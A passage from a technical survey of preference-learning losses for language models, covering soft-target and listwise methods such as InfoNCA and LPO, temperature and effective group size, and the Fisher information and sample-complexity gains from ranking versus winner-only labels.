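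The optimum also does not change when the responses come from somewhere other than the reference model, as they do in UltraFeedback. The guessing game no longer applies, but a policy that satisfies $s_i=r_i/\tau+C$ everywhere still minimises the loss on every group. This is a property of the softmax over the group, and simpler losses lack it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that training with a plain weighted likelihood, $-\sum_i q_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$, leads to a policy proportional to the sampling distribution times the weight. With the same weights as the softmax loss, it reaches $\pi^*$ only if the responses come from the reference model.

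The normaliser $Z$ doesn't cancel when the loss has no group of responses to compare. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) fits each response's log probability to its own target, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r/\tau-\log Z$, so it has to estimate $Z$ from a set of reference samples and freeze the estimate before training. An error in that estimate shifts every target for the prompt, but the method can train on single responses from any source.

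### The target on fixed datasets

Chen, He and colleagues called their loss InfoNCA and tested it on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using GPT-4's ratings as rewards. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. DPO scored 7.34 with one pair per prompt, chosen as in Zephyr, 7.22 with the best response paired against each of the other three, and 7.38 with all six pairs. The soft target thus beat pairwise losses trained on the same four responses. Human raters preferred InfoNCA to single-pair DPO 56.9 percent of the time, but they preferred best-against-each DPO to single-pair DPO slightly more often, 58.1 percent of the time. GPT-4 supplied both the training scores and the MT-Bench grades, which may explain some of the difference between the benchmark and human results.

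InfoNCA depends only on differences between scores, so good responses can lose probability, as they do under DPO. Chen, He and colleagues also proposed NCA, a loss that treats each response separately. One term raises the response's implicit score in proportion to its target weight, and another lowers it with equal weight for all K responses. When trained on pairs of reasoning answers, NCA raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.7 on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests with NCA, compared with 25.5 with DPO and 24.5 before either method was applied.

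Two papers from 2025 reuse the group softmax with other targets. *ADPO* (Anchored Direct Preference Optimization; Wang, 2025) allows any target $q$ and any "anchor" in place of the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,q^{1/\beta}$, which includes the result above as a special case. Wang reports improvements of 12 to 93 percent over "standard DPO" in twelve tests with noisy labels, and versions with more than two responses came first in eleven of them. But that baseline has a uniform anchor, so it omits the reference model that DPO uses. The improvements therefore combine the effect of soft targets with the effect of having a reference model, and they aren't evidence that ADPO beats DPO as people run it.

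Sun and colleagues build one target for each of UltraFeedback's rating criteria and average the targets with adjustable weights. If response A is more honest and response B is more helpful, both get a share of the averaged target. For four models, the method's average score over six benchmarks was 1 to 5 points higher than DPO's, but the comparison changes the target, the number of responses and the use of criteria together.

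### Listwise Policy Optimization

The methods above use one reference model and one dataset throughout training. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (LPO; Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the target to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new responses and a program checks them. One round of LPO has four steps.

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy, $\pi_b$, and let it write K responses to each prompt. The program gives each response a reward $R_k$, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
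2. Compute the target. Among all ways of dividing a weight of one over the K responses, LPO takes the one with the highest average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current division. This is the objective from the start of the section, cut down to K responses, and the solution has the same form: the softmax of $R_k/\tau$ plus the log ratio between the current policy and $\pi_b$. For fresh responses that log ratio is zero and the target is the plain reward-softmax.
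3. Project. LPO adjusts the weights of the model so that the softmax over $\log(\pi/\pi_b)$ moves toward the target. The "forward" version minimises $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is the cross-entropy above up to a constant. The "reverse" version minimises $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.
4. Discard the responses and start again from the new policy.

Forward KL becomes large when the policy gives almost no weight to a response that has some weight in the target, so minimizing it tends to keep some weight on every correct response. Reverse KL becomes large when the policy gives weight to a response that has almost none in the target.

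Step 4 changes the role of the temperature. With a fixed reference model, the temperature determines which policy training converges to. In LPO, each round starts from the result of the last, so if every round were optimized perfectly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{tR/\tau}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. As $t$ grows, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward at any temperature, and a lower temperature only reduces the number of rounds this takes.

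Qu and colleagues take their temperatures from existing methods. They show that the first training step of GRPO equals a reverse-KL step toward a reward-softmax target whose temperature is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The related methods Dr.GRPO and MaxRL correspond to temperatures of 1 and the group's mean reward, respectively. If two of eight responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.433, and the GRPO target gives the two right answers a combined 77 percent of the weight. Dr.GRPO gives them 48 percent and MaxRL 95 percent.

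Take two responses, one right and one wrong. Let $d$ be the lead of the right answer's score over the wrong one's, and let $q_w=\sigma(1/\tau)$ be the right answer's weight in the target. The forward loss is then

$$L=-q_w\log\sigma(d)-(1-q_w)\log\sigma(-d)$$

which has the shape of DPO with a softened label. At GRPO's temperature, 0.5 for such a pair, the label is 0.88 for the right answer, and the push ends when its lead reaches 2. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the first term is left and the formula is DPO's with beta at 1. The resemblance ends with the formula. DPO trains on a fixed set of human or model judgments and measures drift from one reference model for the whole of training, while LPO measures it from a copy that is one round old. A pair with two right answers gives LPO equal weights and nothing to learn, whereas a DPO dataset would still name a winner.

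As K grows, the responses cover more of what the policy could write, and the target approaches the full $\pi^*$ built on the current policy. For finite K, Qu and colleagues prove that an exact projection always raises the group's average reward, unless the weights already match the target. In the example of two right answers in eight, the average would rise from 0.25 to 0.77. This result concerns only the relative weights within the eight responses. Probability can still leave the group, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. In practice, LPO also clips each token's probability ratio, which limits how far one batch can move it.

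The experiments compare LPO with the three methods at matched temperatures, so only the projection differs. The main runs all used K = 8. The tasks were a number puzzle called Countdown, competition mathematics, programming and geometry with diagrams. That gave 15 pairings, and both versions of LPO had higher average accuracy during training in 13 of them. The final results on six mathematics benchmarks were:

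| Model | Temperature taken from | Existing method | LPO, forward | LPO, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dr.GRPO | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MaxRL | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr.GRPO | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | MaxRL | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

The forward version gained between 0.4 and 2.8 points. It also led in all 15 training comparisons on a looser measure that counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With a 14-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 problems, it took 70 training steps to match GRPO's best result in 200.

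Two smaller experiments by Qu and colleagues help explain the gains. In the first, they kept the target but replaced the group softmax with the plain weighted likelihood, and performance dropped sharply, so the target alone does not explain the gains. The plain likelihood only pushes the probabilities of responses up, while the softmax also pushes some down. In the second, they made one update per batch instead of the usual two, and reverse LPO became practically indistinguishable from GRPO, as the theory predicts. Its advantage elsewhere must therefore come from the second update, when the policy has already moved away from the copy that generated the responses.

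Qu and colleagues also varied the group size K from 2 to 32 on Countdown, and LPO's lead over GRPO was clearest in the small groups. None of these experiments includes a pairwise loss such as DPO, and the main ones give every method the same eight responses. They therefore compare ways of using a group but don't show whether using a group works better than using pairs.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) presented nearly the same method a month earlier. In one test, a small transformer had to reverse sequences of ten tokens and received a reward only for a perfect answer. With K = 8, it failed on 7.4 percent of sequences when trained with Kaddour's method and 50.4 percent when trained with GRPO.

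### Temperature and the useful size of a group

If the target puts nearly all its weight on one response, the policy is trained to imitate little else, however many responses the group contains. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, which equals K when all weights are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. For the four answers in the table of targets, it is 3.0 at temperature 5, 1.7 at temperature 2, and 1.0 at temperature 0.5.

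For large groups there is a simple formula. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The effective share of the K responses approaches the squared mean of the weights $e^{r/\tau}$ divided by the mean of their squares, and for a normal distribution both have closed forms:

$$\frac{\big(E[e^{r/\tau}]\big)^2}{E[e^{2r/\tau}]}=\frac{e^{2\mu/\tau+s^2/\tau^2}}{e^{2\mu/\tau+2s^2/\tau^2}}=e^{-(s/\tau)^2}$$

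The mean reward $\mu$ cancels, and only the ratio of spread to temperature matters:

| Spread divided by temperature | Effective share | 64 responses count as | K for ten effective responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 50 | 13 |
| 1 | 37% | 24 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 11% | 7 | 95 |
| 2 | 1.8% | about 1 | 546 |

The fall is steep because multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{r/\tau}$ moves its centre up by $s/\tau$ standard deviations. When $s/\tau$ is 2, the average response under $\pi^*$ is better than 98 percent of what the reference model writes, so a group of 64 contains one or two responses that good.

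This approximation holds for large K, and 64 is too small when the ratio is 2. The formula includes rare, extremely good responses that would carry much of the weight, but most groups of 64 contain none of them. The weights in a typical group are therefore more even, with an effective size nearer six by a rough calculation. This evenness isn't reassuring, because it comes from missing the responses that matter most. Rewards of 1 and 0 behave better because their effective share can't fall below the fraction of right answers. In the example with two right answers in eight, the effective size is 3.3 at GRPO's temperature.

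When the effective size is low, extra responses add little to what the policy should imitate, but they are still useful because the loss pushes them down. To benefit from larger groups, a developer has to either raise the temperature, which makes each step more conservative, or accept that most of the group serves as contrast.

Kaddour standardises the rewards in each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which avoids choosing a temperature for each scoring scale. Without this step, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would spread the target probability across the responses, while rewards of 100, 0 and −100 would put almost all of it on the best one, even though the ranking is the same. GRPO's temperature has the same effect as standardising. Both methods hold the ratio of the rewards' standard deviation to the temperature at 1, so with normally distributed rewards, the effective size of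 a large group is about 37 percent of its actual size.

### What scores keep and what they let in

With a fixed temperature, responses with nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights. If A had scored 9 and B 8.9, a temperature of 2 would give them 49 and 46 percent of the weight. A winner label would give A all of it. If a small change in the judge's scores then put B ahead, the winner label would move all the weight to B, but the soft target would hardly change.

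Standardising loses part of this. Four responses with scores of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7 are practically equal, and at a fixed temperature of 2 each gets between 23 and 27 percent. After standardising, the first gets 61 percent and the last 4 percent, as they would with scores of 9, 6, 3 and 0. Much of the spread in such a group may be noise from the judge.

Using the reward model's scores also brings its errors into the target. An error of $\delta$ in a response's reward multiplies that response's weight by $e^{\delta/\tau}$ before normalising, whether or not it changes the order. Suppose the judge misses the addition error in C and scores it 8.5 instead of 4. The winner is still A, with 9, so the winner label doesn't change. But at a temperature of 2, the soft target gives C 39 percent of the weight instead of 6, and the policy learns to imitate a wrong answer. If the judge scores C 9.5, the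 winner label does worse, because it puts all the weight on C, while the soft target gives C 51 percent and A 40. Errors affect a winner label only when they change the winner, and larger groups offer more chances for that to happen.

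## How much information does a larger group contain?

A richer label is useful only to the extent that it helps a model predict the judge's preferences. At least for a simple reward model, we can calculate how much it helps, and the amount differs sharply depending on whether the judge picks a winner or ranks the whole group.

### Counting the possible labels

The crudest measure is the number of different labels a judge could give. A comparison of two responses has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. Naming the best of K responses has K possible outcomes, or $\log_2 K$ bits. A full ranking has $K!=K\times(K-1)\times\dots\times 1$ possible outcomes, or $\log_2 K!$ bits.

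| K | Bits, winner only | Bits, full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 15.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 44.3 |

By this count, a ranking of 16 responses contains as much information as 44 comparisons. But these figures are upper limits on the information a label can contain about the order of K particular responses. Developers want to learn the reward function, which should also predict choices between responses that nobody has compared.

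A reward model would learn little from a ranking that is random or one that is obvious in advance. If all four answers to 17 × 24 were word-for-word copies of answer A, a judge who had to rank them would produce one of the 24 possible orders at random. That label would have the full 4.6 bits, all of them noise. At the other extreme, if the order of the four answers is obvious to everyone, the label has almost no bits because its outcome was already known.

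### Fisher information for a linear reward

A better measure is *Fisher information*, which describes how precisely a label lets us estimate a model's unknown parameters. Suppose each response has one measurable feature $x$, such as how much of its working it shows, and the judge's reward is $\theta x$ with an unknown weight $\theta$. Real reward models use thousands of features, but their last step is usually a similar weighted sum. Theorists still make the same assumption, for example in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026).

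The Fisher information in a label is the average squared slope of its log probability with respect to $\theta$. A steep slope means a slightly different $\theta$ would have made the label noticeably more or less likely. Information from independent labels adds up, and with many labels the variance of the best estimate of $\theta$ is about one divided by their total information.

For winner-only feedback, the probability that response $i$ wins is a softmax of the rewards. The slope of its logarithm is

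$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log P(i\text{ wins})=x_i-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\,x_j$$

This is the winner's feature minus the group's average, weighted by the softmax probabilities. Squaring it and averaging over the possible winners gives the variance of $x$ within the group, with the same weights. If the rewards are nearly equal, every $p_j$ is close to 1/K and the information is

$$I_{\text{win}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

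Let $v$ be the variance of $x$ over all responses the model might write to the prompt. When the K responses are independent samples, the formula gives $(1-1/K)\,v$ on average. This is less than $v$ because the sampled values of $x$ are closer to their own mean $\bar{x}$ than to the true mean.

A Plackett-Luce ranking is a series of winner draws from K responses, then K−1, and so on down to two. With nearly equal rewards, chance decides which responses remain after each draw, so a draw from $m$ responses contributes $(1-1/m)\,v$. The contributions add up because each slope averages to zero whatever happened in the earlier draws:

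$$I_{\text{rank}}=v\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)=(K-H_K)\,v,\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

With many features, $v$ becomes their covariance matrix and the factors in front stay the same. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derive the same factor for rankings in a setting where every item has its own unknown score. In units of $v$, the results are:

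| K | Winner only | Full ranking | Winner only, per response | Full ranking, per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 5.28 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 12.62 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

### What a label is worth

The values in the winner-only column stay below 1, and a pair gives 0.5. So when rewards are close, naming the best response in a group gives less than twice as much information as labeling one pair, however large the group is. Going from two responses to four gives half of the possible improvement, and going from eight to 16 adds only 0.06.

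As K grows, a ranking of K responses contains more information, both per label and per response. A ranking of eight contains as much information as 10.6 independent pair labels. The gain per response slows down because the information per response, $1-H_K/K$, can't exceed 1. A pair gives 0.25 per response, so a ranking can give at most four times as much. It gives 3.2 times as much at K = 16 and about 3.6 times at K = 44.

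The best group size therefore depends on whether responses or labels are scarce. Ignoring the benefit of covering more prompts, the 1,200 responses from the first section give 300 units of information as 600 pairs. As 150 groups of eight, they give 792 units if the judge ranks each group, but only 131 if the judge names only the winner. K = 2 is the best group size when responses are scarce and the judge names only winners. When labels are scarce and responses are plentiful, a larger group is always better, though not by much.

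The bit counts help estimate a judge's effort. A judge who ranks eight responses by comparing two at a time may need 16 or more comparisons, because the ranking contains 15.3 bits and each comparison provides at most 1 bit. Sixteen comparisons of fresh responses would give 8 units of information, against 5.28 for the ranking, but would require 32 responses instead of eight. Ranking saves effort only if the judge can take in several responses at once, or if reading them takes longer than deciding between them.

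The Plackett-Luce model also explains the ceiling of 1 unit per response. It is equivalent to a judge who forms a noisy impression of each response, equal to its reward plus a random error, and then sorts the responses by impression. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. If the judge reported the impressions as numbers, a group of K would give K−1 units. (The missing unit is the judge's overall generosity, which differences between scores don't reveal.) A ranking can't contain more information than the impressions it is based on. For eight responses, the impressions would give 7 units. The ranking preserves 5.28 of them, or 75 percent, and the winner label preserves 0.875, or one eighth. In general, a winner label preserves 1/K of the information in the impressions.

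Hajek and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,024 items. They generated full rankings and cut each one into smaller rankings of K items, so every item appeared equally often at every group size. They then estimated the items' scores. When all items had the same true score, the squared error grew roughly fourfold as K fell from 1,024 to 2, which matches the limit above.

Published theorems show a similar contrast between winner-only labels and rankings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that when only the winner is labeled, group size changes the error only by a constant factor. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that ranking the top $m$ items can gather information $m$ times faster than naming only the winner.

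### Why 28 pairs are not 28 observations

A ranking of eight responses gives 5.28 units of information. It contains 28 pairs, and 28 independent comparisons at 0.5 units each would give 14. The ranking gives less because its pairs overlap, so one misjudged response can make several of them wrong at once.

A short calculation shows what the all-pairs loss makes of them. When all the scores are equal, each win pushes a response up by 1/2 and each loss pushes it down by 1/2. If the K−1 comparisons were independent, the total push would have a variance of $(K-1)/4$. In a ranking, the total push is $(K+1)/2$ minus the response's rank. Since the rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to K, the variance is $(K^2-1)/12$. Dividing one by the other gives

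$$\frac{(K^2-1)/12}{(K-1)/4}=\frac{K+1}{3}$$

For K = 8, the gradient has three times the variance it would have if the pairs were independent, so the apparent 14 units of information amount to 14/3, or about 4.67.

| K | Pairs | Units if the pairs were independent | Units the all-pairs loss uses | Units in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
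| 8 | 28 | 14.00 | 4.67 | 5.28 |
| 16 | 120 | 60.00 | 10.59 | 12.62 |

The last two columns help in choosing between pairwise and softmax losses. The Plackett-Luce loss can use all the information in a ranking, while the all-pairs loss uses 88 percent at K = 8 and never less than 75 percent. Most of what a ranking adds therefore comes from the label and the extra responses, whichever loss a developer chooses. When the feedback names only the winner and the rewards are nearly equal, the choice makes no difference, because both losses update the model in the same direction. Both extract 0.88 units of information from naming the best of eight responses, although counting its seven pairs separately would suggest 3.5.

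The overcounting does matter when estimating how certain a result is. By the same calculation, each nine-response ranking that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT gave 36 pairs but only as much information as about 11 independent ones. A developer could avoid the problem by splitting each ranking into pairs that share no response. Hajek and colleagues point out that these pairs are independent under the Plackett-Luce model. But eight responses yield only four such pairs, which contain 2 units of information, so this method loses more than half of the information in the ranking.

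Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, measured the effect in surveys. They asked participants to choose between or rank short profiles, such as descriptions of invented election candidates, and then broke the rankings into pairs. The formula implies that the true standard error should be $\sqrt{(K+1)/3}$ times the one that treats pairs as independent, or 1.15 times for K = 3, 1.29 for K = 4 and 1.53 for K = 6. The measured ratios were somewhat higher, at 1.22, 1.43 and 1.78, probably because each participant answered several questions and people's answers resemble their own earlier ones. Even plain pairs, for which the formula gives 1, had a ratio of 1.05.

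Splitting a group into pairs also biases the estimate for some kinds of label. Full rankings don't cause this bias, because under the Plackett-Luce model each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if a judge prefers response A to B three times out of four, prefers A to C just as often, and has no preference between B and C, the softmax weights are 3, 1 and 1. If the judge names only the worst of the three, A comes last 10 percent of the time, and B and C each come last 45 percent of the time. Each label gives two pairs, in which the other two responses beat the worst one. In these pairs A beats C 4.5 times as often as C beats A, so fitting a pairwise loss gives an estimate that the judge prefers A to C 82 percent of the time instead of 75, however much data is used.

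*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains which pairs avoid this bias. The label must single out a response and identify everything ranked below it, and the pairs between that response and those below it must have equal weight. Naming the best response meets these conditions, but naming the worst or splitting a ranked group into an upper and a lower half does not. The conditions don't apply when a judge or program marks each response right or wrong separately, since those marks are not part of a ranking.

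### Clear winners and close contests

So far the rewards have been nearly equal. When they differ more, the outcome of a comparison is easier to predict, so the label contains less information. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses Fisher information to choose comparisons for reward models, illustrates this with a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

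To put numbers on this, take a feature that doesn't affect the judge's choices, so that it is equally common in good and bad responses. A developer may still need data to find out that its weight is zero. The information about this weight in a winner label averages

$$\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i^2\Big)\,v$$

When all $K$ responses have equal rewards, the information is again $(1-1/K)\,v$. A pair contains 0.50 units of information when its rewards are equal, 0.39 when they differ by 1 point, 0.21 at 2 points and 0.09 at 3 points.

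Unequal rewards remove a larger share of the information from winner labels than from full rankings. Suppose one of four responses has a 90 percent chance of winning and the other three are equally good. Naming the winner then gives 0.19 units of information, compared with 0.75 if all four were equally good, because the judge's choice is easy to predict. A full ranking gives 1.30 units instead of 1.92. It keeps more of its information because the judge usually still has to order the three equally good responses, and that order is hard to predict.

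The twofold limit for winner labels also depends on nearly equal rewards. The sum of squared probabilities is the inverse of the effective sample size from the previous section, with a temperature of 1. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a group of 64 has about 24 effective members, so its winner label gives about 0.96 units. A random pair label gives only 0.36 units on average, because in many pairs one response is much more likely to win. The winner label therefore gives about 2.6 times as much information as a random pair label. Choosing pairs with similar rewards can raise the average to about 0.5 units per pair, which restores the limit of two.

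The advantage of rankings grows in the same way. When the true scores ranged from −2 to 2 in the simulation by Hajek and colleagues, the error with pairs was about six times the error with the largest groups, instead of four times. A random pair from that range gives 0.33 units of information, or 0.166 per response, which is about a sixth of the ceiling.

### Best, worst and everything between

The Plackett-Luce model has an odd property that affects how far one should trust the figures for rankings. Because the judge's errors have a long upper tail, a mediocre response sometimes wins by luck, but a good response rarely finishes last. Finishing last is therefore strong evidence. The response in last place has lost draws in which its chances of winning were 1/K, 1/(K−1) and so on up to 1/2. These chances add up to $H_K-1$, and the information in naming only the worst response comes to

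$$I_{\text{worst}}=\frac{K}{K-1}\,(H_K-1)^2\,v$$

For eight responses this is 3.37 units, nearly four times as much as naming the best.

This asymmetry comes from the assumed shape of the errors. If a judge instead picked the worst response by a softmax over negative rewards, the label would contain $1-1/K$ units, just like a winner label. There is little reason to think that human judges follow the Plackett-Luce model closely at the bottom of a ranking, so the value of the lower ranks is less certain than the value of the winner. *Two for the price of one* (2022) randomly assigned people to rank the options, name the best and worst, or name the best two. People who named the best and worst gave consistent first choices, but their second choices performed worst of the three methods. Still, *Obtaining more information from conjoint experiments by best-worst choices* (Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek,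 2010) found considerably more information in best-and-worst labels than in best-only ones.

### Ranking versus choosing in experiments

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) compared the two kinds of label directly in a robotics experiment. The researchers wanted to teach robots what people want by showing people possible movements. Their reward was a weighted sum of a few features, as in the derivation above. In a driving simulator, the features included the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. The researchers chose the true weights, simulated a user with those weights, and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones.

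In both the driving simulator and a spacecraft-landing game, the simulated user answered 25 queries per run. Each query showed three or five options, and the user either chose the best or ranked them all. Learning the weights was significantly faster from rankings than from choices, with three options and with five. Rankings of three options also worked as well as choices among five.

The formulas put these results in the same order, except that ranking three options should have beaten choosing among five, and the two performed equally. Choosing gives 0.67 units with three options and 0.80 with five, while ranking gives 1.17 and 2.72. An exact match would be surprising, because the formulas assume random options with similar rewards, and Palan and colleagues selected each set of options to be as informative as possible. The users were also simulated, so the results don't include the extra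 effort and mistakes that ranking five options might cause in people.

Market researchers obtained similar results by adding one rank at a time. In *Rank-order conjoint experiments*, Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek simulated 50 respondents who compared products in sets of three or four. Asking for the second-best option as well as the best improved the accuracy of the estimates by about 50 to 60 percent, and asking for the third-best improved it by a further 30 percent. For sets of four, the formulas give reductions in squared error of 47 and 26 percent. They kept the sets small because earlier research had found that people rank their lower choices less reliably in long lists.

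*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with text. The experiment used 30,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each question, and turned every question and answer into 100 numerical features. A simulated judge with random weights ranked small sets of answers according to the Plackett-Luce model. For the same number of labels, the learned model put fewer pairs of answers in the wrong order when each label ranked three answers instead of two. Part of this gain comes from showing the judge more answers.

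Robinson and colleagues tested human participants while holding the number of items fixed. Participants saw 12 profiles per topic, either as six pairs or as four sets of three to rank. Ranking made the standard errors 12 to 13 percent smaller, compared with about 18 percent in the calculation for pairs taken from rankings. Part of the shortfall may come from differences in taste between participants, which add uncertainty that more ranking by the same people cannot remove. In a further experiment with two, four or six profiles at a time, the reduction reached 55 percent at six. The researchers still recommend four for most surveys, because the assumptions needed to split a ranking into pairs become harder to defend as the list grows.

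## Do learning guarantees improve with group size?

Fisher information measures how much information one label contains. Developers also want to know how many labels a method needs to reliably find good responses. Theorists answer this with *sample-complexity bounds*, which relate the number of labels to a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and a small chance of failure $\delta$.

An upper bound on the number of labels shows that a particular method, given that many labels, has error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A lower bound shows that any method given fewer labels than the bound fails to achieve this on at least one problem of the kind studied. Both usually ignore constant factors, so halving the number of labels needed would not change them.

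An upper bound can be far higher than the number of labels a method needs, because proofs replace complicated quantities with simpler, larger ones. If the bound grows with K, the proof's approximations may just be looser for larger groups. With full rankings, the number of labels needed can't grow with K, because a developer can keep two responses at random from each ranking and discard the rest. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order of those two follows the Bradley-Terry model, as an ordinary pair label does, so the best method for rankings never needs more labels than the best method for pairs.

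### Finding the best of n responses

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* considers a pool of $n$ responses with fixed but unknown scores. In each round, the method selects K of them, and a judge who follows the Plackett-Luce model names the winner. The goal is a near-best response, meaning one that would beat the true best with a probability above $1/2-\varepsilon$. The upper and lower bounds agree, up to logarithmic factors, that this takes on the order of

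$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

labels. K doesn't appear in this formula, so larger groups improve the result by a constant factor at most.

One of the paper's algorithms shows why K drops out. It keeps a current champion, groups it with K−1 challengers, and asks for the winner of that same group many times. If a challenger wins clearly more often than the champion, it takes the champion's place. Larger groups mean fewer groups, but in an evenly matched group each response wins only one time in K. The algorithm therefore needs more labels per group to collect enough wins. The total is about

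$$\frac{n-1}{K-1}\ \text{groups}\ \times\ \frac{2K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\ \text{labels per group}$$

With 100 responses, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 328,000 labels for pairs and 182,000 for groups of ten. The factor K/(K−1) is 2 for pairs and approaches 1 as groups grow, so larger groups can reduce the number of labels by at most half. Fisher information gives the same twofold limit for winner-only labels.

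If the judge ranks the top $m$ responses instead of naming only the winner, the required number of labels falls by a factor of $m$, because each of the $m$ choices is about as informative as a separate winner label. For the top four of ten responses, the Fisher information formulas give 3.9 times the information of naming the winner, close to the predicted factor of four.

The pattern is the same when the goal is to rank the whole pool. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, require a ranking in which no two responses are in the wrong order unless their scores are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. With winner-only feedback, this takes on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(n/\delta)$ labels for any group size K. Feedback that ranks the top $m$ responses in each group again divides this number by $m$. Their algorithms first find a strong response to use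 as a pivot, include it in every group, and estimate how each other response compares with it. This takes about $n$ estimates, while comparing every pair would take about $n^2/2$.

These results assume the Gumbel errors of the Plackett-Luce model. In *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, Saha and Gopalan (2020) allow other distributions, such as normal or uniform errors. Their upper bound for winner-only feedback is on the order of $(n/c^2\varepsilon^2)\ln(K/\delta)$, where $c$ measures how strongly a small difference in reward affects two responses' relative chances of winning. This bound doesn't fall as K grows either. They also prove that no method can do better across all error distributions with the same $c$.

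That is a worst case, however, and large groups can help more under particular distributions. Repeating the Fisher information calculation with normal errors and nearly equal rewards shows that the winner of eight responses provides as much information as about 3.6 pair labels, and the winner of 16 as much as about 5.2. Under Plackett-Luce, the figures are 1.75 and 1.9. Normal errors have a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel errors Plackett-Luce assumes, so a mediocre response is less likely to win a large group by luck. The twofold limit therefore comes from the Plackett-Luce model, though the gain with normal errors is still modest for a group of 16.

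### Bounds that get worse with K

A pool of unrelated scores is a poor model of language, where a judge's opinion of one response helps predict the next. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume instead that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, as in the Fisher information calculation. They start from a fixed dataset of $T$ rankings and compare the Plackett-Luce loss with the loss summed over all pairs, as in InstructGPT. Apart from factors that don't depend on K or $T$, their upper bounds on the error in the estimated weights are

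$$\text{Plackett-Luce: }K^2\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{T}}\qquad\qquad\text{all pairs: }\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{T}}$$

The first bound is 16 times larger at K = 8 than at K = 2, and offsetting this would take 256 times as many rankings. The second bound doesn't depend on K, so it is no smaller for rankings of nine responses than for the same number of pairs. If these bounds matched the real errors, developers would have reason to avoid the Plackett-Luce loss.

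Zhu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They think the factor of $K^2$ probably comes from loose analysis, and they consider only small groups, citing advice not to ask people to compare more than seven options. They also derive how the errors behave as $T$ becomes very large. In that limit the order reverses and the Plackett-Luce loss has the smaller variance, because it is the correct likelihood for a Plackett-Luce ranking and maximum likelihood uses all the available information in large samples.

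A simulation supported the large-sample result. Zhu and colleagues drew three random features per response, generated 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted a model with each loss. As the number of rankings grew, the Plackett-Luce loss had the smaller error, and its advantage over the all-pairs loss was larger with nine responses than with four. In the Fisher information calculation, this advantage also grows with K.

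Other methods have similarly pessimistic bounds. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, collect the earlier guarantees for ranking feedback and find none that improves with K. One of these, the bound for Thekumparampil and colleagues' DopeWolfe method, grows as $K^3$. Yet DopeWolfe did better with rankings of three than with pairs in the Nectar experiments described in the previous section. Lee and colleagues also saw its error fall as K increased in their own tests, and they suspect that the bound is loose.

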